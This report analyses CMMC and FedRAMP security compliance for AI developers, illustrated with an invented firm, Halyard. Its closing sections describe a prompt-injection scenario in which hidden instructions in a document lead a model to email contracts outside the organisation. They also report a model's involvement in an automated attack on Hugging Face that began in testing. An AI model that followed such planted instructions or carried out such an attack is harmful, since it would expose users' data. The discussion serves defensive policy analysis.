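The code repository does not fit neatly into any of CMMC's five categories because it holds no CUI but does hold scripts that the engineers copy into the enclave. If it also supplies the enclave's firewall settings automatically, Halyard should probably treat it as a security protection asset. If engineers could paste part of a manual into it, it is at least a contractor risk managed asset.

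Halyard might also want to offer the government service to state agencies. FedRAMP's scoping rule does not prevent this, but the IL5 rule would require separate hardware for those agencies. Halyard would have to give them up as customers or run a third environment.

### What a small boundary saves and what it hides

Halyard has good reason to keep the boundary small, because it has to pay for the safeguards on every machine inside as well as for the assessment itself. A small boundary often protects the Navy's data better too, since six people can reach the manuals instead of several hundred, and nobody runs experimental code next to them.

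However, the result provides very little information about systems outside the boundary. A CMMC status belongs to an information system, not to the company as a whole, and the same 110 requirements apply whether the boundary contains an enclave for six people or the entire company. Halyard could meet all of them while its unreleased models sat on a training cluster with weak passwords. A higher level does not guarantee wider coverage, since the eCFR text allows a Level 3 boundary to be smaller than the Level 2 boundary it builds on. Anyone who relies on the result should ask for a description of the boundary as well as the certificate.

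A small boundary can also be wrong on its own terms. One way to check is to list every account, tool and system that can change something inside it, and then see which of them the company has left outside. Some kinds of sharing deserve particular attention:

- Shared administrators. If the same person runs the commercial and government services from one laptop, malware on that laptop may reach both.
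- A shared identity system. Whoever controls it can create a new administrator account for the government service, whatever separation there is between the servers.
- A shared build pipeline, the set of tools that turns source code into running software. An attacker who slips code into it may not need to break into the government service at all, because Halyard will install the code there itself.
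- Shared support. InfusionPoints warns that common support queues, on-call rotations and emergency access can bring in people whom the official list of administrators leaves out.
- Files that leave. Backups, logs and tuned weights often end up in company-wide storage, and the government's information goes with them.

Halyard can share one identity system across the whole company if it puts that system inside the boundary and secures it to the same standard. Leaving out a system the service relies on is a mistake, because intruders have reached authorized services from systems outside the boundary before. FedRAMP's scoping rule requires providers to document how information flows through the service, which gives assessors a practical way to catch this mistake. If the documentation shows information flowing from a system outside the boundary, the assessor should ask what someone who controlled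 that system could do.

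## Meeting the CMMC requirements and scoring them

Once a company has drawn its boundary, it has to meet the requirements of its CMMC level on the systems inside and report the result.

Level 1 has 15 requirements for protecting FCI, including controlling who can log in, updating malware protection and escorting visitors. The company assesses itself every year and has to meet all 15. Level 2 has 110 requirements for protecting CUI and requires an assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for CUI in the department's "most critical programs and technologies", as the eCFR text describes them. DIBCAC will not start a Level 3 assessment until the company has a perfect score from an outside Level 2 assessment.

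A senior company official also has to affirm every year that the company still complies. The department keeps the results in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), a database that contracting officers check before awarding a contract.

### Which attackers the requirements address

A few examples show whom the requirements would stop.

Levels 1 and 2 of CMMC both require a company to wipe or destroy a drive that held government information before discarding or reusing it. This protects against someone with no hacking skills who buys a used drive and reads the government's information on it.

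At Level 2, users need a password and a second proof of identity, such as a hardware key. This stops an attacker who has only guessed or stolen the password.

Another Level 2 requirement explicitly treats employees as possible attackers. It has companies train their staff to recognize and report signs of an insider threat. But this depends on colleagues noticing unusual behavior, and a careful insider may not show any.

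At Level 3, the company has to search its own systems for intruders who "evade existing controls". This makes sense only if someone skilled has already broken in and is staying hidden, as an APT usually does.

These examples suggest, mostly correctly, that Levels 1 and 2 protect only the confidentiality of government data and that CMMC explicitly addresses APTs only at Level 3.

The first is consistent with some gaps in the list. SP 800-171 requires a company to keep its backups of CUI confidential, but not to make backups or test whether they work. An attacker who encrypts a contractor's drawings and demands a ransom could therefore do great damage, even if the contractor meets all 110 requirements. But "only" is too strong, because patching, malware protection and limits on who may change a system also help keep data accurate and available, even though NIST chose them mainly to keep it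 secret.

The second claim holds for the text of the requirements. Level 2 mentions insiders and attacks but not APTs. Even at Level 3, only one of the 24 requirements, on awareness training, uses the term. Others are clearly meant to counter such attackers, including those for a 24-hour security operations center, plans for supply chain risks, and cryptographic checks that nobody has altered critical software. These checks protect integrity, so Level 3 also goes somewhat beyond secrecy.

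Threats influence the lower levels only indirectly, through the program office's choice of level for a contract. The regulation directs the office to consider the threat of losing the information, along with factors such as how critical the mission is. Concern about an attacker can therefore move a contract up to Level 3. But every company at a given level must meet the same list of requirements, regardless of who is trying to break in.

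### How the scoring works

A Level 2 assessment starts at 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement that the company has not met:

score = 110 − 5a − 3b − c

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the numbers of unmet requirements at each value. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a requirement is worth five points if its absence could lead to "significant exploitation of the network, or exfiltration of CUI", three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if the effect would be limited or indirect. Like the FIPS 199 grades, these values depend on consequences, not on who the attacker is.

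The rule assigns five points to 42 requirements, three points to 14, and one point to 51. Two more are worth either five or three points, depending on what is missing. A company loses five points if it has no multi-factor login, and three if only remote and privileged users have it. It loses five points if it does not encrypt CUI, and three if it encrypts CUI with software that the government has not validated. The last of the 110 requirements is the system security plan, which has no point value because an assessor cannot complete the assessment without one. A company that had a plan but met no other requirement would score −203.

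An assessor marks a requirement as met only if the company satisfies every part of it and has final documents to prove it. Drafts don't count. However, the rule is more forgiving about two kinds of known weakness:

- An enduring exception is a system that the company cannot feasibly fix, such as test equipment that has to match hardware already in the field. If the security plan describes it, the requirement counts as met.
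- A temporary deficiency is a fixable problem that usually arises after the company has put a safeguard in place, such as a patch that breaks the validation of its encryption. If the company documents the problem and shows progress, this also counts as met, and there is no standard time limit.

Both exceptions are reasonable, since no working network is free of such problems, but they mean that a company with a score of 110 can still have security weaknesses it knows about.

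A company that doesn't meet every requirement may get a conditional status while it finishes the work. Under section 170.21 of the regulation, *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, it must score at least 88 out of 110 points and list the unmet requirements in a plan of action. It can put off only some requirements. *Understanding POAMs in CMMC 2.0*, a summary by the vendor The Net Effect, explains that these are the one-point requirements that don't come from Level 1, plus encryption that is in use but not validated.

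The limit on which requirements a company can put off often matters more than its score. A company that misses 22 eligible one-point requirements scores 88 and gets the conditional status, while one that misses a single five-point requirement gets no status even though it scores 105.

The company then has 180 days to fix everything on the list and pass a second check, which covers only those items. In the meantime it can win contracts, according to the Federal Register text of the department's 2025 contract rule. If the company misses the deadline, its status expires, and it cannot win further contracts that require that status until it earns a new one. The department can also use the usual contract remedies on work already under way.

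Level 3 scoring is simpler because each of the 24 requirements is worth one point. A contractor loses the same one point for failing to hunt for intruders as for failing to keep an up-to-date inventory.

### Scoring Halyard twice

Halyard, the invented AI developer, tunes a model for the Navy in a small enclave. Its training cluster is outside the boundary. In its first self-assessment, it finds that nobody scans the enclave for known software flaws, which costs five points. It encrypts some CUI with software that the government has not validated, which costs three. It also misses four one-point requirements, including the insider threat training. Its score is:

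110 − 5 − 3 − 4 = 98

This score is well above 88, but Halyard can't put off the scanning. Its engineers set up a scanner and rescore the enclave at 103. Every remaining requirement can wait, so Halyard gets conditional status and 180 days to finish.

Suppose two versions of Halyard have identical enclaves. In the first, researchers log in to the training cluster with hardware keys, engineers patch it every week, and a security team monitors it day and night. In the second, researchers share passwords, the software is months out of date, the cluster keeps no logs, and nobody scans it. The table also shows what would happen if the second version did its Navy work on the cluster.

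| | Well-guarded cluster, outside the boundary | Poorly guarded cluster, outside the boundary | Poorly guarded cluster, inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost in the enclave | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Points lost on the cluster | 0, since nobody assesses it | 0, since nobody assesses it | 20, for shared accounts, missing patches, missing logs and no scanning |
| Score | 103 | 103 | 83 |
| Result | Conditional status | Conditional status | No status |

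The two Halyards with the cluster outside the boundary get the same score, even if the first spends millions of dollars guarding its unreleased models and the second neglects them. The planned extension of CMMC to AI systems could change this.

This is mostly fine for the Navy, because its manuals are not on the cluster. The exception is the base weights, which come from Halyard's own systems, where an intruder could alter them before anyone copies them into the enclave. Level 2 requires Halyard to monitor and control traffic at the edge of the enclave, so an assessor would look at how the transfer works. But a tampered model can pass through a well-controlled transfer, and malware scanners are not built to recognize this kind of tampering. Weak security on the cluster could therefore harm the Navy without affecting the score.

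### How reliable self-assessment has been

All of this assumes contractors score themselves honestly. The evidence on self-assessment is patchy but not encouraging, beginning with the Inspector General's 2019 findings that led to CMMC.

In March 2025, the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case. According to the Justice Department, the company had reported a score of 104 in 2021. An outside consultant told it in 2022 that the real score was −142, but it did not correct the reported score until after it received a subpoena.

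Georgia Tech agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000 to settle a Justice Department case, without a finding of liability. The department alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist, and that a lab doing defense research had gone without antivirus software. If the allegations are right, the main problem was the boundary of the assessment, because the score did not describe any system that held the government's data.

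Both cases began with whistleblowers, so they show how wrong a self-reported score can be, but not how often scores are wrong. Broader estimates come largely from companies that sell compliance products or services. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers surveys by two such companies, Kiteworks and CyberSheath. *The DoD Said This Was Out of Scope*, from a third vendor, Summit 7, claims that roughly 75 percent of defense companies never implemented the controls. That figure is more a debating point than a measurement, though it would be surprising if the true share were tiny.

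Self-assessment carries more risk for a dishonest company than it did in 2019. A senior official now has to sign the affirmation, which makes it harder to blame a false score on a junior employee. The department can also send DIBCAC to check, and DIBCAC's result overrides the company's. How much this deters false scores depends on how often DIBCAC visits.

Outside assessment is also imperfect, because two honest assessors can disagree about the same network. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits assessors, lists "inconsistent conformity interpretations" among the problems it wants reform to fix.

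### What the program costs

When the department announced the current framework in 2021, it estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, according to GAO. The lowest figures are for self-assessments. The Small Business Administration estimated about $593,800 for a small firm, which probably includes the cost of the safeguards as well as the assessment.

Summit 7 argues that CMMC only verifies requirements that come from other rules, which would justify leaving out the cost of meeting them. This is legally correct, but a contractor that had quietly ignored the 110 requirements would have to pay to meet them once someone checked, so for that company the full cost does come with CMMC.

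In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running*, Callye Keen, who runs a small defense manufacturer, said the company has to choose every year between compliance and another machine, a robot or an engineer. For a frontier AI developer, though, even the highest of these estimates is small next to the cost of a large training run. The bigger burden is probably that engineers work more slowly when they have to work inside an enclave.

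Assessors were also in short supply. GAO counted 92 authorized C3PAOs and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, for a defense industrial base of about 200,000 companies. If only one company in ten needed an outside assessment every three years, each C3PAO would have to do about 72 a year. GAO found that the department had not documented how it would deal with insufficient capacity. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that relying too much on waivers could undermine the program. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems, and four months later it suspended the outside assessments altogether.

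### The suspension of July 13, 2026

The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the suspension of the move to Phase 2 and all later CMMC milestones. Phase 2 would have begun on November 10 and made outside Level 2 assessments a normal condition of winning contracts that involve CUI. The department said CMMC had created "prohibitive compliance costs" and was driving innovative companies out of defense work.

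The department suspended the outside assessments at Level 2 and the DIBCAC assessments at Level 3, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026), a legal blog. So CMMC does not currently verify the requirements written to address APTs.

Much else stayed in force:

- Program offices can still require self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2, as Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* notes.
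- The older duties for CUI continue, including those to post scores and report cyber incidents, and so does the risk of a False Claims Act case, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026).
- The government can still inspect contractors. The department promised "select government-led assessments", without giving a number.

A reform task force met for the first time three days later. It includes officials from the department's acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, the Small Business Administration and the White House. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, declined to name the members but promised to publish their report. She said the task force would review the underlying NIST requirements as well as CMMC, and consider whether they were right for current threats.

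The task force also asked industry for comments in order to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on smaller and non-traditional companies, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that the task force had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, by September. Davies said that more than half supported the pause and some level of reform. This is a fairly weak endorsement, because the request was about burdens and probably attracted the companies that felt them most. Summit 7 objected that the department was asking companies which controls worked when those companies had never implemented them.

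"Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies said at a conference that month, and gave two reasons. The first was that an assessment checks a company at one point in time, while attackers keep changing their methods. This is true, but it applies at least as much to the self-assessments the department kept, which companies at Level 2 also repeat only every three years.

The second reason was Davies's complaint that CMMC is all about data and does nothing to make a manufacturing line resilient. The regulation mentions industrial equipment, but mainly to decide how far an assessment should cover it. An AI developer's training cluster is in much the same position as a parts maker's production line, because the business depends on it but the assessment can leave it out if it holds no CUI. To address this complaint, the task force would have to change what CMMC protects as well as how often anyone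 checks compliance.

### The case for outside assessment

Katie Arrington helped create CMMC and later served as the department's chief information officer. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) argued that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB argued similarly in its response to the task force. It called the use of private assessors "the converse of bureaucracy" and supported cuts to unnecessary costs and duplicate paperwork. The Cyber AB has an interest in the outcome because its main job is to accredit the firms whose work the department suspended.

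They still have a good case on the narrow question of whether scores are true. The department relied on contractors' word before, and its Inspector General found that this did not work. In the MORSECORP case, an outside consultant found the real score. The assessors asked Davies how the department would now prove that contractors follow federal policy, and Davies acknowledged that this was something "we need to resolve".

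As a compromise, companies could score themselves while DIBCAC checks a random sample, with heavy penalties for false scores. This would cost small firms less than assessing every company, and it might deter cheating nearly as well if the sample were large enough. It would do less for companies that make honest mistakes, because most of them would never be checked.

None of these options would change the result for the two Halyards. A C3PAO would confirm the enclave's score of 103 points and would have no reason to score the cluster.

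The suspension was still in force in early December. The task force had outlined its reform steps by late October, according to Federal News Network, but the department had not announced whether outside assessments would return. Some contractors had also interpreted a change to the purchasing rules as delaying CMMC until 2028. *No, CMMC Wasn't Pushed to 2028*, a post by the vendor Hive Systems, disputes that interpretation.

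The department suspended the assessments through two memoranda and left Part 170 in place, so it could probably resume them faster than it could write new rules. A developer that holds CUI has good reason to keep its evidence in a form an outside assessor would accept. It needs much the same evidence to defend its own score if the Justice Department asks.

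## Getting FedRAMP and Defense Department cloud authorization

The July suspension of outside CMMC assessments did not apply to the cloud programs. A developer that wants agencies to use its hosted model usually still needs an independent assessor to examine the service, and it has to keep supplying evidence to stay certified.

### FedRAMP step by step

Halyard, the invented developer, wants FedRAMP certification for its government service. It starts by grading the data that agencies will enter. Its customers plan to draft reports and summarize internal documents. A leak would do serious but not catastrophic harm, so the data is moderate under FIPS 199, which points to Class C. *FedRAMP Controls*, a guide from the consultancy Elevate Consult, describes Class C as suited to services that a whole agency might use and Class D as suited to mission-critical ones. Halyard should ask its likely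 customers before it chooses a class, because changing it later requires a new assessment.

The next step is to find the matching requirements. According to Elevate Consult, the Rev5 baselines that FedRAMP published in 2023 had 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. FedRAMP has since revised them. For the 20x track, Knox Systems counts 56 Key Security Indicators at Low and 61 at Moderate. Halyard chooses 20x because FedRAMP will soon stop accepting new Rev5 certifications. A developer that needs Class D still has to use Rev5.

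FedRAMP began taking 20x applications for Classes B and C on August 31, 2026, a date it had announced in FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). For Class C, the certification rules of FedRAMP lead to roughly this order of work:

1. Halyard gets a listing in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the public catalog of cloud services.
2. It puts together a certification package. This contains an overview of the service, evidence for each requirement, and a sample of the report that it will later have to file every quarter.
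3. It hires an assessor that FedRAMP recognizes. The assessment can be at most three months old when Halyard applies, although an assessor can refresh one that is up to nine months old by reviewing only what has changed.
4. It confirms that the package matches the current state of the service, no more than seven days before it applies. Halyard has to submit the application itself. FedRAMP used to let assessors do this, but found that it confused people about who was responsible for the contents.
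5. FedRAMP reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service. Each agency then decides whether to use it.

Halyard pays its own assessor, an arrangement that *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) called a conflict of interest. FedRAMP (2025) announced that it would act as the assessor itself for three of the first AI services on the 20x track, which it had never done before. Under this plan the vendor doesn't pay its assessor, but the same office examines the service and decides on it. That office also had a stake in the result, since it was helping agencies adopt these tools quickly.

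Those services had received priority under an August 2025 policy. To qualify, a chatbot needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers, according to FedRAMP (2025). It also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months. Its developer had to guarantee that anything a model learned from a customer's data would stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise. None of the criteria covered how the developer protected the model.

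After certification, FedRAMP requires Halyard to file a quarterly report that lists changes to its package, vulnerabilities it has decided to accept, the agencies that use the service directly, and any reportable incidents. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, providers used to have one hour to report any security incident, but the deadline now depends on the class of the service and the severity of the incident. It ranges from 15 minutes for a serious incident at Class D to one business day for a minor one at Class A or B.

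FedRAMP's new rules also change how providers should treat software flaws. According to FedRAMP's summary of the changes, providers consider whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, and how much harm could follow. This makes some thinking about attackers part of routine work. For example, a severe flaw on an isolated test server can wait longer than a moderate one on the login page.

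### From written descriptions to automated tests

Under the older process, a provider describes in writing how it meets each control, and an assessor reads policies, interviews staff and examines samples to check whether the description matches what the provider does. For example, the provider might write that every administrator logs in with a hardware key. If an engineer turns off that rule for a few accounts a month after the assessment, the description is wrong, but nobody may notice until the next assessment.

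A 20x provider at Class C needs at least two automated methods of checking each Key Security Indicator, and has to keep running them. Halyard could have one script read its identity system's settings every hour and another try to log in to a test account without a key. Either would probably catch the engineer's change the same day.

The indicators are also broader than the controls they replace. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires a provider to persistently review how effective its security training is, including special training for developers and for employees in high-risk roles. FedRAMP maps it to more than ten controls and control enhancements in SP 800-53. FedRAMP has therefore removed less than the drop from 323 controls to 61 indicators suggests.

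The training example also shows where automation gets difficult. A script can easily confirm that every employee finished the course, but completion is weak evidence that the course worked. Sending staff fake phishing emails and counting who clicks would be a better test. FedRAMP largely lets providers choose what evidence to use, so two companies can satisfy the same indicator with evidence of very different quality.

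FedRAMP piloted the approach at the Moderate level between November 2025 and March 2026. Its enthusiastic review of the pilot, FedRAMP (2026), credits the approach with freeing security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance", though some enthusiasm is to be expected because FedRAMP designed the process. The more useful finding is that assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deeply and widely to test.

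That is a serious gap in a system where the provider writes the tests. A script that checks the wrong list of accounts will report success every hour and build up a long, reassuring record. Assessors can catch this by reading the tests' code as well as their results. According to FedRAMP's review, reading the code also sped up the government's own review, so there is little reason not to make it standard practice.

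### The attacks that FedRAMP counted

Both tracks specify what a provider must do but little about which attackers it should stop. FedRAMP has, however, scored its controls against ATT&CK, a public catalog of techniques that intruders have used in real attacks. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, maintains the catalog.

FedRAMP compared each SP 800-53 control in its High baseline with version 8.2 of ATT&CK, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors. FedRAMP had earlier used a similar framework from the National Security Agency. The aim was to help agencies and providers prioritize the controls that work best against current threats.

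FedRAMP therefore counted the attacks in that version of the catalog. They include phishing, logging in with stolen passwords, breaking into public websites, tampering with a supplier's software, and copying files out of cloud storage. Much of the catalog comes from investigations of state-backed groups, so the exercise covered more than ordinary crime.

Version 8.2 dates from early 2021, however, before agencies used chatbots for everyday work. It has no entry for hiding instructions in a document so that a model will follow them, or for corrupting a model's training data. MITRE covers such attacks in a separate catalog called ATLAS. In FedRAMP's scoring, a control would have earned no credit for protecting a hosted model from either attack.

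Scoring a control by the number of techniques it hinders ignores how much damage each technique could do. A hardware key, which helps against phishing, stolen passwords and password guessing, would score higher than a rule that two people must approve any copy of the model weights. That rule hinders only a few techniques, but one of them might be the most damaging attack the company could suffer. ATT&CK also concentrates on what outside intruders do after they target a network, and it covers less about employees who misuse access that their jobs require.

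A provider can still use this kind of scoring to decide which controls to improve first, but must implement every control in the baseline regardless of its score.

### What the impact levels add

The Defense Department builds on the FedRAMP evidence and adds requirements that get stricter as the data gets more sensitive. IL2 covers public data, IL4 covers CUI, IL5 covers unclassified national security systems and CUI that needs more protection, and IL6 covers secret data. The table combines the level comparison from the earlier edition of DISA's guide with DISA's later changes to separation and vetting.

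| | IL2 | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Software keeps customers apart on a public cloud | Stronger virtual separation between customers | Hardware reserved for federal customers | A closed environment, including its management systems |
| Provider's staff | Basic background check | Mainly US citizens and permanent residents, with a fuller investigation | As at IL4 | US citizens with a Secret clearance |
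| Connection | The internet | The department's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway | As at IL4 | The department's Secret network |
| Monitoring | The provider watches the service and reports through FedRAMP | The department's own defenders also watch the gateway and the military office's systems | As at IL4 | Similar, with cleared staff on the Secret network |

DISA rarely says which attacker a requirement is for, but the purpose is usually clear enough.

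Separation mainly defends against other customers, or against someone who has taken over another customer's account. On a shared server, such an attacker might read another customer's data by exploiting a flaw in the software that divides the machine. At IL5, an attacker would first have to get onto hardware that only federal customers use. At IL6, even an intruder in the provider's unclassified management network should have no path to the service.

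The rules on citizenship and vetting address employees who work for a foreign government or could come under pressure from one. Requiring citizenship makes more sense as a limit on legal pressure than as a test of who will sell secrets, because a foreign state can more easily compel its own nationals, especially those with family at home, while citizens have sold secrets too. A provider can also reduce the number of people it has to trust. AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) advertises "zero operator access" for the system that runs these models, meaning that Amazon's staff should have no access to it. If that is correct, bribing an operator would achieve much less.

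The gateway at IL4 and IL5 makes the service harder to reach from the internet and also protects the department from the service. An intruder who took over a chatbot that thousands of soldiers use could try to move from there into the military network, and the gateway gives the department a place to detect and block the attempt. IL6 has no ordinary internet connection, so a remote attacker has to go through a person, a supplier or a file that someone carries in, such as an AI service's model.

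The department's own defenders monitor for intruders, including APTs, who have already got past every other defense. They search in addition to the provider and do not depend on it to notice or admit a problem.

Nearly all of these additions apply to whoever runs the service, not whoever trained the model. Halyard could employ a researcher with no background investigation to help train the model that an IL5 service later runs, because the vetting rule would apply only if the researcher also had access to the service. A foreign intelligence agency that wanted to change the model's behavior would have good reason to approach the research team first.

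### Which models have which authorization

The earliest route to the higher levels was through Microsoft. Phillips (2025), a Microsoft vice president, writes in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* that the company's government clouds could offer OpenAI's models at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 from September 2024, and at IL6 from February 2025. The models reached the Top Secret cloud at about the same time, under separate rules for the intelligence agencies.

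OpenAI's table of compliance by product shows that its direct FedRAMP versions of ChatGPT and the API, the interface through which customers' software reaches the models, reach only FedRAMP Moderate. The versions in Amazon's government cloud reach FedRAMP High and IL5. The claim that "OpenAI has IL5" is therefore true of only some products, even when the others use the same model.

ChatGPT Mil is a third arrangement. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom product for GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform. It would run in an authorized government cloud, and OpenAI would not train its public or commercial models on the data. The product launched more than six months later, on August 31, according to MeriTalk. Grok for Government launched the same day from Starshield AI, part of the company formed by the merger of xAI and SpaceX. The Department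 of War release on ChatGPT Mil describes the product as accredited for CUI at IL5.

Anthropic followed the cloud companies' route early, announcing in April 2025 that Claude had reached FedRAMP High on Google's cloud and in June that it had reached FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 on Amazon's. The Defense Department also planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, but the two sides fell out over contract terms that would have barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in lethal autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that the department then designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal judge ruled against the designation in August. Claude's absence from GenAI.mil therefore results from that dispute and is not evidence of weaker security.

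| Model and service | Authorization | Date | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure Government | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | September 2024 | Microsoft's cloud |
| OpenAI models on Azure's secret cloud | IL6 | February 2025 | Microsoft's cloud |
| Claude on Google Cloud | FedRAMP High | Announced April 2025 | Google's cloud |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | Announced June 2025 | Amazon's cloud |
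| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Live since December 2025 | Google's own service |
| Gemini for Government | FedRAMP 20x pilot, Class B | Held by November 2026 | Google's own service |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API | FedRAMP 20x pilot, Moderate (now Class C) | Announced April 27, 2026 | OpenAI's own service |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud | FedRAMP High, IL4, IL5 | Announced June 25, 2026 | Amazon's cloud |
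| ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Launched August 31, 2026 | OpenAI's custom product in a government cloud |
| Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | IL5 | Launched August 31, 2026 | Starshield AI's government product |
| Anthropic's own government products | FedRAMP certification in progress | As of November 2026 | Anthropic's own service |

The dates mark different events. A launch can come well after the authorization it depends on, and an announcement may come some weeks after the decision.

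The Defense Department has also made agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The table omits these agreements because they do not authorize the department to put secret data on the companies' services. Each service still needs approval at IL6, or at a higher classification if the data requires it. A company can get that approval through a cloud that already has it.

### OpenAI's two dates

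OpenAI's FedRAMP certification seems to have two starting dates. OpenAI (2026) announced its 20x Moderate authorization on April 27, 2026, but its FedRAMP Marketplace listing gives the status as "FedRAMP Certified", Class C, "As of 1/9/2026", more than three months earlier.

January 9 is most likely the date of an earlier authorization at Low. It cannot be the date of the Moderate authorization, because the first services received one on March 6, according to FedRAMP's review of the pilot. FedRAMP had written in December that it expected three prioritized AI services to finish the Low process in January, and ChatGPT Enterprise was first on its priority list. The Marketplace probably kept the date of OpenAI's first certification and changed the class when the company moved up to Moderate.

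The date might also come from the Moderate pilot, for which FedRAMP was reviewing proposals from January 5 to January 9. This explanation is weaker, because being accepted into a pilot would not make a service certified. The "Certified Since" field in the listing is blank, so the listing cannot confirm either explanation.

The label is newer than either date. FedRAMP switched to its new terms on May 4, according to its change log, and must have applied them to the old entry.

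Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* gives a third date, January 2025, for the first certification of a government version of ChatGPT. FedRAMP did not announce 20x until March 2025, so this is probably a mistake for January 2026 or a confusion with the January 2025 launch of ChatGPT Gov.

OpenAI could therefore offer agencies service at the Low level from early 2026 and at the Moderate level from late April 2026. The listing also describes the certification as a 20x pilot. FedRAMP has shown pilot and full certifications separately since October 21, and OpenAI did not go through the full process that opened in August.

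### When the model changes

An assessor examines a service at one point in time, with the models it contains then. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models to the public on July 9, 2026, and a company spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that federal customers could use them one day later. OpenAI's existing authorization covered them.

This would have been difficult under the older rules. A provider planning a significant change first met the agency official who had authorized the service and explained the likely effect on security. Unless the two agreed that the change was routine, the provider wrote a formal request and hired an assessor, according to FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*. In February 2026, FedRAMP announced in *Delivering Significant Change* that providers could notify their customers instead of asking for permission. FedRAMP blamed the old process for encouraging companies to build separate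 government versions of their products.

FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sorts changes by how much risk they bring:

- Routine recurring changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes add or modify features without significant new security risks. The provider has to notify FedRAMP and its agency customers within 10 business days *after* finishing.
- Transformative changes alter the risk of the service and need much more planning. The provider gives notice 30 business days before starting, again 10 business days before, and twice more afterward. It should also have an assessor review the plan if the change needs human validation.
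- A change to a different certification class requires a new assessment.

The rules give adding models to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, provided that it does not expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects the data in a different way, such as training on it, is an example of a transformative change. FedRAMP seems to have written these examples with AI developers in mind, since neither appears in its May 2025 draft guidance on changes.

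That draft also made the provider "solely responsible" for choosing the category and let it make adaptive changes without consulting an assessor. The 2026 rules likewise leave the evaluation to the provider, but require it to keep records that FedRAMP can request.

OpenAI had said in April that it would use this process to expand its government service. If it treated GPT-5.6 as an adaptive change and finished on July 10, it had until July 24 to send the notice. By then, agencies could have been using the models for two weeks. The notice should include a plan for checking any affected security indicators, a copy of the impact analysis, and a summary of any new risks.

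So probably no independent assessor reassessed anything before agencies got GPT-5.6, and the rules did not require a reassessment. Nextgov/FCW's account mentions the existing authorization but no new assessment. After an adaptive change, FedRAMP expects the provider to verify "existing functionality and secure configuration." For a new model, this would mean confirming that the login rules, encryption and logging still work, and that prompts still stay inside the government service.

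There is a good argument for leaving it at that. Most of what the assessor examined, including the servers, administrators and network connections, has not changed, so someone trying to steal an agency's files from storage faces the same obstacles as before. Developers now release models every few months, and fully assessing each one could leave agencies using models a generation old. Older models may be easier to manipulate, so delay could also weaken security.

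But a new model can change what an attacker can do, even if it runs on the same servers. Suppose Halyard's service lets the model read an employee's files and send email. An attacker sends the employee a document with hidden instructions to find certain contracts and email them to an outside address. The old model usually fails halfway through. The new model is better at long tasks and carries out the instructions. Every automated test of Halyard's login system and encryption still passes, because the attacker didn't need to defeat either.

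This change looks transformative under the general tests in FedRAMP's rules, which cover any change that "alters the service risk profile", but adaptive under the specific example, because no data goes to a new service. The example bases risk on where data flows, which is easy to check, while the danger here comes from how the model behaves. A provider under pressure to release quickly will naturally prefer the example.

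GPT-5.6 is a good reason to take the general test seriously. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the series, was involved in an automated attack on the AI company Hugging Face that began in a testing environment. The attack suggests that the model's abilities had become relevant to security, and that an impact analysis limited to servers and settings would have missed something important, though it doesn't show that the government service was unsafe.

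FedRAMP could fix much of this without returning to the old approval process. It could require a provider to test each new model against hidden instructions and similar attacks, with the tools and permissions that agency users will give it, and to include the results in the notice. Even five business days' notice before release would also help, by letting an agency keep a new model away from its most sensitive work until someone had read the analysis.

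The choice of models is also becoming part of the service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* offers agencies all the "flagship" GPT models in its commercial API but does not name versions. An agency that authorizes the service on that description in effect accepts models that OpenAI has not yet built.

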